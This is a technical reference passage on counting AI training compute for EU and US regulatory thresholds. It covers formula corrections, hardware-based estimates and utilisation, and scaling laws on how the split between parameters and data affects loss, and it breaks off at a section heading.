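The Commission restricts its formula to "large" dense models so that the compute used by attention is negligible, but its test for "large" is faulty. A footnote requires the number of parameters to be significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. Practically every language model meets this condition, because parameters number in the billions and input tokens in the thousands. A developer should instead compare the model's width with one twelfth of the number of input tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues do. For example, if a model with a billion parameters and a width of 2,048 is trained entirely on inputs of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth of the input is about 10,900 tokens. The model has 90,000 times that many parameters, but its width is only a fifth of that number, and attention would use more than five times as much compute as everything in the simple formula.

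Few developers train mainly on inputs that long. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula in most cases, and a more detailed one if training moves to inputs of 100,000 tokens or more. Mixture-of-experts models may need the correction at shorter lengths. Routing reduces the compute used by the experts, but every token still goes through attention, so attention makes up a larger share of the total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the training compute per token of four models for inputs of 4,096 tokens. The table compares these figures with the simple formula's results, in billions of operations per token.

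| Model | Active parameters | Simple formula | Zhao and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (mixture of experts) | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen 72B (dense) | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

Attention probably explains most of the gap for the two DeepSeek models. The Qwen figure is harder to explain, because correcting for attention can only raise the count. At 250 billion operations per token, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24, which is still well under the EU threshold.

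### Frozen and reused parameters

Developers sometimes train only part of a model and keep the rest fixed. Meta did this when it added image recognition to Llama 3, by training new layers while leaving the language model's own parameters alone. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass, and the error signal still has to travel back through it to reach any trained layers that come earlier. Only the calculation of its own change drops out. Frozen parameters therefore cost four operations per token instead of six, and Erben and colleagues give the total as:

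(2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × tokens

Suppose a developer adds two billion new parameters to a frozen model of 70 billion and trains on 100 billion tokens. The total is (2 × 2 × 10^9 + 4 × 72 × 10^9) × 10^11, or 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Applying the usual formula to all 72 billion parameters would give 4.3 × 10^22, and applying it to the new ones alone would give 1.2 × 10^21, which is far too low. The factor of four can be too high if every frozen layer comes before the first trained one, because the backward pass can then stop at that trained layer, and the frozen layers need only the forward pass's two operations per parameter per token.

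The formula 6ND severely undercounts compute for models that use the same parameter many times on one input. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies a small grid of parameters at each position in the picture. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, applying a grid of nine parameters at all 50,176 positions takes about 900,000 operations in the forward pass, while counting two operations per parameter would give 18. The formula also undercounts, though by less, for a language model that sends each token through the same block of layers several times. In these cases the developer needs to use the Commission's general rule, which multiplies the actual number of operations in one forward pass by three and then by the number of training examples, including repeats.

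### Reinforcement learning

The factor of six assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate it first, and each token takes a forward pass. Models store their intermediate results for earlier tokens, as Zhao and colleagues explain, so each pass only has to process the newest token. Generation therefore takes about 2N operations per token, plus attention. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, the total is about 8N per token.

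The compute used to generate training data rises quickly when the developer discards answers. For one part of Llama 3's post-training, Meta had the model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used a scoring model to choose the best. If the answers are equally long, generating them took 20N to 60N operations for each token Meta kept, and training on that token took another 6N, for a total of 26N to 66N. The bare formula would miss about three-quarters to nine-tenths of that compute. Whether generation belongs in the total depends on the rule, but a developer that has to include it must count all the tokens generated as well as those trained on.

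Direct preference optimisation needs an extra forward pass, in which an earlier version of the model assigns probabilities to the answers. Erben and colleagues therefore used 8ND instead of 6ND to calculate their figure for Tülu 405B.

### Numerical precision

The formats FP32, FP16 and FP8 use 32, 16 and 8 bits per number, and each halving typically lets a chip do twice as many operations per second. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so using FP8 doesn't change V3's total compute.

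Erben and colleagues support the rule by comparing models trained with the same number of operations. A model trained in FP32 performs only slightly better than one trained in FP16, although it takes about twice as long to train. If regulators weighted operations by their number of bits, a developer could halve its declared total by switching from FP32 to FP16 and still get almost the same model.

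*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule in a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The rule would count either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number in FP16, whichever is higher. For FP8 and FP16, the result is the same as the Commission's. A run in FP32 would count about double, if conversion follows the number of bits. This would affect few developers, because large training runs seldom do most of their computation in FP32.

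The coefficient is harder to set for one-bit models such as BitNet, in which each parameter in the main matrices takes one of only two values in the forward pass, so multiplying by it just keeps or flips a sign. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. They divide 6 by 38.3, the ratio of the energy used by an ordinary multiplication and addition (7.66 picojoules) to that used by their BitNet counterparts (0.20 picojoules). But this is a ratio of energy, and the footnote that derives it refers to inference, which has no backward pass. Elsewhere they recommend counting the operations that the chips actually perform. The coefficient would then be about 4, because the forward pass and the step that carries the error signal back still need additions, and calculating each parameter's change still needs both a multiplication and an addition.

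For a one-bit model with 30 billion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, the three coefficients give very different answers:

- 6ND gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- 4ND gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP
- 0.16ND gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Only the last figure is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Under the Commission's rule, the second figure appears to be the right one if the remaining additions are floating-point operations. If the model also stores its intermediate results as integers, much of the forward pass may contain no floating-point operations. The American laws would still count that work because they include integer operations, but the EU Act would not.

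### Working out a total

A developer can put these corrections together in five steps:

1. List the phases of training that count under the rule in question. Separate any that differ in input length, in which parameters train, or in whether the model generates its own data.
2. For each phase, find the active parameters and the tokens processed, with repeats. Where the model writes its own training data, record the tokens generated as well.
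3. Correct the operations per token. Add attention if the input length is more than a small fraction of 12 times the width, use four operations for frozen parameters and two for generation, and count a reused parameter every time the model uses it.
4. Multiply operations by tokens in each phase and add up the phases.
5. Round at the end. The Commission asks for two significant figures in a notification, as in 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The unrounded total should decide whether the model is over the threshold, since 1.04 × 10^25 is over and would round to 1.0 × 10^25.

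A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model has 40 billion active parameters, 60 layers and a width of 8,192. Its developer pre-trains it on 36 trillion tokens in inputs of 8,192 tokens, and on another trillion in inputs of 131,072. Fine-tuning uses 50 billion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates four trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on one trillion of them. After pre-training, inputs are short enough that attention adds negligible compute.

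| Phase | Tokens | Operations per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, short inputs | 36 trillion | 2.64 × 10^11 | 9.51 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training, long inputs | 1 trillion | 6.27 × 10^11 | 0.63 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 50 billion | 2.40 × 10^11 | 0.01 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating | 4 trillion | 0.80 × 10^11 | 0.32 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 1 trillion | 2.40 × 10^11 | 0.24 × 10^24 |
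| Total | | | 1.07 × 10^25 |

The developer would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and notify the Commission. If it had applied 6ND to the 37 trillion pre-training tokens and counted nothing else, it would have found 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and concluded that it was below the threshold.

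## Calculating compute from hardware records

A developer can also work out training compute from its chips, without knowing the number of parameters or tokens. The European Commission calls this the hardware-based approach and multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The Commission calculates training compute as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips (not parameters), L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed, or the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed that training achieves. For example, a thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform 1,000 × 2.59 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP.

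The number of chips and the hours usually come from billing or scheduling records, and the peak speed comes from the manufacturer. The developer has to measure or assume the utilisation, which is the source of most of the error.

### Chips and time in a large cluster

The number of chips often changes during a run. The Commission therefore lets a provider divide the run into periods with a constant number of chips, apply the formula to each and add the results. If the chips are of different types, the provider uses a weighted average of their peak speeds. The provider should count only the chips used in the run. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a cluster of 24,000.

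Large runs also stop often, because the chips work in step and one failure can force the whole job to restart. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training, about one every 2.8 hours, but still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They suggest that regulators accept cluster-wide averages, since logs for every chip would be unwieldy.

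The time and utilisation figures have to cover the same period. If a developer counts every hour from start to finish, its utilisation figure has to account for stoppages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model trained on Nvidia B300 chips, reports 21% utilisation for steady pre-training and 18% when the slow steps after each restart are included. Using 21% for all the steps, including the slow ones, would overstate the compute by a sixth.

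### Busy time and achieved speed

Utilisation in the formula means something different from GPU utilisation in Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), which documents the software that monitoring tools use. The guide defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one program was running on the chip. A chip that runs one small program continuously would score 100%, even if it spent most of that time waiting for data.

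The formula needs the share of peak speed, which engineers call model FLOP utilisation and which is always well below 100% in practice. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) attributes the shortfall to memory limits, scheduling, program structure and communication delays between chips. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%.

The "average percentage of GPU utilisation" that the Commission asks for must mean the share of peak speed, because otherwise the calculation would not give the number of operations. The phrase sounds like the percentage of time the GPUs are busy, which is what a monitoring screen shows. A provider that used a busy-time figure of 95% for a run that achieved 35% of peak speed would report 2.7 times the true total.

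Training software usually calculates model FLOP utilisation as follows:

utilisation = operations per token × tokens per second per chip ÷ peak speed

The software takes the operations per token from the model's design. When a developer puts the software's utilisation figure into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and leaves operations per token × tokens, which is the architecture-based calculation. The two estimates then agree almost automatically, and any mistake in the operations per token appears in both.

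*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts training job on 288 Nvidia chips. The job's software reported 54% utilisation, but counters built into the chips showed 26%. The software overstated the operations because its formula did not allow for one feature of the model's design.

Their alternative uses only the counters, multiplying the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are active by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. It requires no information about the model, so it gives a separate estimate. In controlled tests, it came within two percentage points of the calculated utilisation after a correction for padding, the extra work a chip does when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into the blocks it processes. Agreement was looser across 608 real training jobs, with a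 correlation of 0.78.

The counters record every matrix operation, including padding and recomputation, and a developer has to subtract the recomputation. Padding adds only 2% to 3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices.

### Peak speed and number formats

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format. The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, according to Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025). In Nvidia's short test runs of that model on 576 chips, BF16 reached 55% of its peak and FP8 reached 44%:

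| Format | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Achieved speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 989 | 55% | 542 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 44% | 863 |

The FP8 run was 59% faster despite its lower utilisation. A developer that combined the FP8 utilisation with the BF16 peak would report half the true compute.

The peak throughput used in the calculation doesn't have to be for the number format used in training, as long as utilisation is measured against the same peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports utilisation for training in a 4-bit format as a percentage of the BF16 peak. Multiplying that percentage by the BF16 peak gives the right number of operations per second, even though the percentage isn't the share of the chip's 4-bit capacity in use.

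Manufacturers sometimes advertise a peak speed for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Nvidia's sparse peak for a system of 72 GB200 chips is 360 × 10^15 operations a second, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. The peak for ordinary dense training is half that. A developer that multiplied the sparse peak by a utilisation measured against the dense peak would therefore report twice the compute it had used.

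### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta (2024) gives the training time of Llama 3.1 405B as 30.84 million H100 hours. At the BF16 peak, those hours amount to:

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

The total then depends on utilisation.

| Utilisation | Basis | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Peak speed throughout | 1.10 × 10^26 |
| 50% | Assumption in the Commission's examples | 5.5 × 10^25 |
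| 41% | Meta's rate on 16,384 chips, with no stoppages | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 37% | The same rate, with 10% of the time lost | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 35% | Rate that matches the simple architecture-based total | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The 41% comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which gives 38% to 43% for the different stages of pre-training. If 10% of the time was lost to stoppages, the result almost equals the 4.06 × 10^25 calculated from the architecture with attention included. Some of this closeness is luck, because Meta said only that more than 90% of the time was useful, and its chip-hours may include some post-training.

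If the chips had run at full speed, the model would be over the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but at any realistic utilisation it is well under. The Frontier Model Forum describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak operations, with no term for utilisation, and suggests that developers might use it for an initial assessment. The result is an upper limit on training compute, provided that all the training took place on those chips. The developer therefore needs to measure utilisation only if the result is over the threshold, as it is here.

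### The 30% margin

The Commission sets its 30% tolerance as a share "of the reported estimate", so it allows more overstatement than understatement. A provider can report up to 43% more than the true figure (100 when the true figure is 70) but at most 23% less (100 when the true figure is 130).

Suppose Meta had assumed 50% utilisation and reported 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate would be acceptable if the true figure was between 3.84 × 10^25 and 7.14 × 10^25. It would narrowly fail if the true figure was 3.79 × 10^25, the simple architecture-based total, but pass if it was 4.06 × 10^25, the total with attention included. A 7% correction to the architecture-based estimate therefore decides whether the hardware-based estimate is acceptable. If Meta had instead reported 3.8 × 10^25 and the true figure was 5.5 × 10^25, the estimate would have clearly failed, since the margin would extend only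 to 4.9 × 10^25.

The difference does not affect this model's legal status, because every realistic figure lies between 10^25 and 10^26. For smaller models, the assumed utilisation can decide which side of a threshold they fall on. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose developers assessed it under the EU rules. From about 250,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips at an average utilisation of 21%, they calculated a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. With the Commission's 50%, the same hours would have given about 1.4 × 10^23, above the threshold.

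The evidence suggests that a default utilisation of 50% is too high. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs across a group of large Nvidia clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, and they considered 35% to 50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the jobs had utilisation data, so the true average could be different.

Utilisation also tends to fall after the main pre-training run. The post-training figures in *EngGPT2* work out at about 25 trillion operations a second per chip, or 8% of the A100's peak. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, utilisation falls to 13.7% for a later stage with inputs of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% with inputs of 512,000. Those two figures exclude attention operations, which grow with input length, so actual utilisation was probably higher. A developer should still measure each stage separately, especially as post-training's share of total compute grows.

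### A tenfold gap in the Commission's own examples

Model H, one of the Commission's unnamed reference models, has one billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 hours to train. The Commission calculated its training compute as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 50% utilisation.

The size, chip type and hours all match *Llama 3.2 1B*, which Meta trained on up to nine trillion tokens. The model has 1.23 billion parameters, so the architecture-based formula gives 6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12, or 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the threshold.

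The two estimates agree only if the chips ran at 5% utilisation. That is possible, but the formula may also miss some of the work. Meta made this model by cutting down a larger one and then using distillation to recover performance. If the hours include training at a larger size, the formula undercounts. Running the teacher models doesn't explain the gap, because Meta lists that time separately. Without a measured utilisation, nobody outside Meta can tell which estimate is closer. The model exceeds 10^23 FLOP only if utilisation was above about 7.6%.

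### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. At the average gap, a provider that reports the higher estimate when the lower one is true is just inside the Commission's margin, but a provider that reports the lower estimate when the higher one is true is outside it. A gap one standard deviation above the average, a factor of about 2.1, is outside the margin in either case.

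They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare an average of the two with the threshold. Their main text uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. Their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is two divided by the sum of the reciprocals and is always lower when the estimates differ. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the harmonic mean is only 1.4% lower, but that can matter near a threshold. For example, if the estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, which is under it. A regulator that adopted the proposal would have to choose which mean to use.

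Erben and colleagues say that taking the geometric mean of the two estimates reduces the typical difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. This follows from arithmetic, since the geometric mean of two numbers 1.4 times apart is 1.18 times the lower one, and it doesn't show that the true figure is within 18% of the mean. If one estimate is good and the other depends on a guessed utilisation, their average is worse than the good estimate alone. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple architecture-based total is 7% below the detailed one, while its geometric mean with the hardware estimate at 50% utilisation is 12% above it.

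Requiring both estimates is still worthwhile, because a large gap is a reason to check for a missing phase, a wrong peak speed or false reporting. But the developer has to say how it measured utilisation. If it calculated utilisation from the model's design, close agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is right.

### What each method hides

Hardware records include everything that ran on the developer's chips, however unusual the training technique. Developers can also share them without revealing much about the model's design, which they often keep secret. For these reasons, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators. The Frontier Model Forum, however, considers the formula approach more precise and often preferable.

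Hardware records don't show which technique used which operations, and this is their main weakness. Erben and colleagues point out that current monitoring tools cannot measure utilisation separately for two programs on the same chip. If a chip trains one model in FP16 while it runs another in FP8, they would apply the FP8 peak to all the work, which may overstate the total. A developer could put each technique on its own chips, but moving data between them may slow training. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques from the total. The Commission's rules do exclude several, including the training of reward models, so a developer that relies on hardware records needs to log those jobs separately.

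Hardware records also miss work done on other companies' chips, such as the generation of synthetic data that the developer bought.

The architecture-based method assigns every operation to a technique, which makes exclusions easy to apply. However, its total includes only the phases that the developer lists, and the calculation doesn't show whether one was forgotten. Comparing the total with chip-hours would reveal a missing phase if it was large enough.

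Hardware records don't show the split between data and parameters. The two invented models from the start of this reference both took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so each would use about 4.2 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, although one has ten times as many parameters as the other. A regulator that also knew the active parameter count could estimate the number of training tokens by dividing the total FLOP by six times that count.

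## How the split between data and parameters changes performance at the same total

A reliable total still leaves open which of the two invented models predicts text better. Researchers answer that kind of question with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. They train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit the formula to the results and use it to forecast larger runs. The most widely used version is:

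L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The other five symbols are fitted constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes E as a floor, because the next word in a text is rarely certain, so no model can always guess it. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Together they are the excess loss, the part that more compute can reduce.

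The constants hold for one recipe, meaning everything about training other than N and D, such as the architecture, data quality and optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters).

### How the law changed between 2020 and 2024

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with more compute should use most of it on a larger model. In their fits, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore called for a model about five times larger, trained on not quite twice the data. Developers followed this advice and trained several of the largest models of the next two years, which had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens.

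Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found, unlike Kaplan and colleagues, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of parameter changes shrinks during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so a model measured partway through a run performed worse than it would have if the run had been planned to end there. This made training on less data look less effective than it is.

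They then tested the prediction. Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and used about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks in another collection. Chinchilla also had a different optimiser and a slightly different mix of data, so the comparison did not perfectly isolate the effect of the split between data and parameters.

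The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of 245 runs from the colours in one of its charts and refitted the law. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of Chinchilla, although the model itself had 20. The refit gives about 20:

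| Constant | Refitted value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 482 | 125 |
| B | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| a | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The large errors on A and B are less serious than they look, because a change in A or B can offset a change in its exponent. The calculations below use the unrounded values.

### The best split for a given total

The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest predicted loss for a given total. If C is fixed and C = 6ND, a developer that adds 1% to N has to take about 1% from D. The size term then falls by a% of itself and the data term rises by b% of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel:

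a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives:

N^(a+b) = (aA ÷ bB) × (C ÷ 6)^b

At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the best split is 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens, or 17 tokens per parameter. The predicted loss is 1.912, of which only 0.095 is excess loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' first method, which takes the best split directly from training curves, gives a similar split of 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Their faulty constants would have given about 150 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens.

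Even with the best split between data and parameters, excess loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), or C^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes only about a third of it.

### What a poor split costs

Suppose that a developer uses k times fewer parameters than the best split and k times more tokens. The total is unchanged and the loss is higher. The cost of the poor split, M(k), is the factor by which the developer could have cut the total and still reached the same loss with the best split:

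M(k) = [(b × k^a + a × k^−b) ÷ (a + b)]^((a+b) ÷ ab)

It follows in three steps:

1. At the best split, the size term is b/(a+b) of the excess loss and the data term is a/(a+b). With the refitted constants that is 51% and 49%.
2. Dividing N by k multiplies the size term by k^a. Multiplying D by k divides the data term by k^b. The expression in square brackets is the resulting growth in excess loss.
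3. Along the best split, excess loss changes as C^−0.178. Raising the growth in excess loss to the power 1/0.178, or 5.6, converts it into compute.

For k = 10, with a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the data, the size term grows 2.23 times and the data term shrinks to 0.43 of its value. Excess loss is 1.35 times higher, and 1.35 to the power 5.6 is about 5.4. The run therefore performs like an optimally split run with 5.4 times less compute. This factor, M, is 1.5 for k = 3 and 28 for k = 30. It is almost the same in the other direction, at 5.6 for ten times too many parameters and a tenth of the data.

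Tokens per parameter rise by a factor of k², because D rises by a factor of k and N falls by the same factor. A model with nine times the best number of tokens per parameter has k = 3 and loses only a third of the value of its compute, while one with 100 times the best number has k = 10 and loses more than four-fifths.

Dividing a model's total training compute by M gives its compute-optimal equivalent, the least compute that would reach the same predicted loss. For the two invented models, both trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the best split would be 240 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens.

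| Model | Predicted loss | k | M(k) | Compute-optimal equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 1.993 | 24 | 19.7 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.926 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

The larger model predicts text better. The gap in loss is only 0.07, but closing it at the best split would take 15 times the compute. By the same calculation, Gopher's equivalent compute at the best split is about half its actual total, while Chinchilla's is almost the same as its total.

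### Equal loss at different totals

A developer may want a smaller model than the best split recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. It can make up for the missing parameters with more data, up to a point. All the models in this table have a predicted loss of 1.912, the lowest that 10^25 FLOP can reach:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
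|---|---|---|---|
| 624 billion | 3.1 trillion | 5 | 1.15 × 10^25 |
| 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 17 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| 156 billion | 13.5 trillion | 86 | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| 78 billion | 95 trillion | 1,220 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 62 billion | 376 trillion | 6,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Below 46 billion | No amount is enough | – | – |

Halving the parameters takes 2.5 times the data and 1.26 times the compute to reach the same loss, a modest increase for a model that needs half as much compute to run. With a quarter of the parameters, the developer needs 18 times the data and 4.5 times the compute. Below about 46 billion parameters, the size term alone is larger than the best model's excess loss, so even unlimited data cannot match that model's performance.

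These models fall on different sides of the legal thresholds. The 62-billion-parameter model would exceed the American threshold of 10^26, although its predicted loss matches that of a model at the EU threshold of 10^25. Nobody is likely to train it, because it would need 376 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as the largest reference models in the European Commission's guidelines used. But the 156-billion-parameter model is an ordinary commercial choice, and it exceeds the EU threshold only because its developer wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

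### A limit in one direction

For a fixed recipe, a given compute total reaches its lowest loss with the best split between data and parameters, and any other split gives a higher loss. A model's compute-optimal equivalent, the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split, is so at most its total. Differences in split can therefore make total compute an overestimate of a model's performance, but not an underestimate.

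This follows from what "best split" means, so it would hold for any law in which loss depends on N and D. The exact formula affects only the size of the overstatement.

So a developer cannot use the split to build an unexpectedly good model under a threshold. With the recipe behind the refitted constants, no split of 10^25 FLOP gives a loss below 1.912. However, a developer whose model is far from the best split can get under a threshold without making the model worse. The 78-billion-parameter model in the table took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A 312-billion-parameter model would have needed only 10^25 FLOP for the same predicted loss, and a slightly better recipe would have taken it below the threshold. The larger model would cost about four times as much to run, which is a strong reason not to do this.

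The limit on loss at a given total holds only for a fixed recipe. Better data or a better architecture lowers the limit, and the total doesn't measure either. A student model that learned from a strong teacher can also beat the limit for its own total, since most counting rules leave out the teacher's training. Two developers with the same total and the same split can therefore end up with different losses, and a model with a smaller total can be better than one with a larger total. Models with equal loss may also differ in ability.

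A regulator may base expectations for a 10^25 FLOP model on typical models. If those models are badly split between data and parameters, a well-split model will perform better than the regulator expects, though still within the limit on performance at that total.

### Newer fits

The law above has separate terms for size and data, which implies that extra data is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this on the Farseer set of 404 runs from *Predictable Scale* (2025) and on their own set of 134, called SK-Grid. They estimated that the benefit of extra data grows with model size throughout the Farseer set. The separate-terms law was accurate in the middle of the range and wrong by up to several percent at lopsided splits.

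Their replacement raises the sum of the two terms to a further power, c:

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c + E

The new law is the same as the old one when c = 1. The fitted values of c on the two sets were between 0.31 and 0.45, so model size and data interact strongly, as Kaplan and colleagues' original formula also assumed. On the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, c was 0.77 and the new law was about as accurate as the old one.

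M(k) survives the change. The best split minimises the expression inside the brackets whatever c is, and two models have the same loss when that expression is the same for both. The same formula therefore applies with the new values of a and b:

| k | Chinchilla refit (a = 0.348, b = 0.366) | Coupled law, Farseer runs (a = 0.32, b = 0.39) | Coupled law, SK-Grid runs (a = 0.73, b = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
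| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 17 |
| 30 | 28 | 24 | 160 |

The Farseer column is close to the refit, but on SK-Grid the penalty for k = 10 is three times as large. Most of that difference comes from the choice of formula. When Videau and colleagues fitted the separate-terms law to the same SK-Grid runs, they got exponents of 0.34 and 0.31, which give an M(10) of 5.0. Larger exponents make the scarcer of data and parameters a bottleneck, so adding more of the other helps little. In the extreme case, a model with k times too few parameters would be no better than one with k times less of both, and M would be k².

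Some evidence supports the larger figure. Videau and colleagues held out the three largest SK-Grid runs and predicted their losses from the rest. The old law's predictions were off by an average of 5.2%, and the new law's by 0.7%. On Farseer's largest runs, the errors were nearly the same, at 2.5% for the old law and 2.3% for the new one. These errors matter because, at 10^25 FLOP, a 1% error in predicted loss corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in the compute-optimal equivalent.

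Studies of overtrained models, those with many more tokens per parameter than the best split, mostly find that the old law fits them poorly. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that the old law could not fit very long runs and overestimated how much they reduced the loss. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), the old law's errors formed a U-shaped pattern across 76 results, while coupled laws fit the data much more closely. If extra data helps a small model less than the old law predicts, the refit's M(k) is too low for overtrained models, and their compute totals overstate their performance by more than the first column of the table suggests.

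The newer fits differ more on the best split. On the Farseer runs, extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the best ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the old law and 20 to 40 under the coupled law. With the SK-Grid constants, it is roughly 80. Videau and colleagues describe 2 × 10^25 as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the largest run in their main Farseer set used 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less. They also found that the best ratio falls as compute grows on one set and rises on the other, and warned that the recipe behind each set influences the result.

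### Mixture-of-experts models

Two mixture-of-experts models could have the same number of active parameters and training tokens, and so the same training compute, but differ in loss because one has many more experts to choose from. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) fits loss to active parameters, tokens and the number of experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds the total number of parameters, the number of experts each token uses and the fraction of those experts that every token uses.

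The theoretical work is more reassuring. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same rate of improvement with data for mixture-of-experts models as for dense models, provided that N counts only active parameters. It also derives a separate penalty for learning to route tokens.

The recipe behind M(k) therefore has to include the design of the experts. A mixture-of-experts model can reach a lower loss than the limit for dense models at the same total compute. The best split for dense models is also a poor guide for these models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 400 training tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter, so it looks heavily overtrained by the first measure and well balanced by the second. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* draws on earlier evidence that the advantage of experts grows with the number of training tokens when the number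 of active parameters is fixed. The dense formula therefore probably exaggerates the penalty for a mixture-of-experts model with many tokens per active parameter, though nobody seems to have fitted an M(k) for one.

### When developers repeat data

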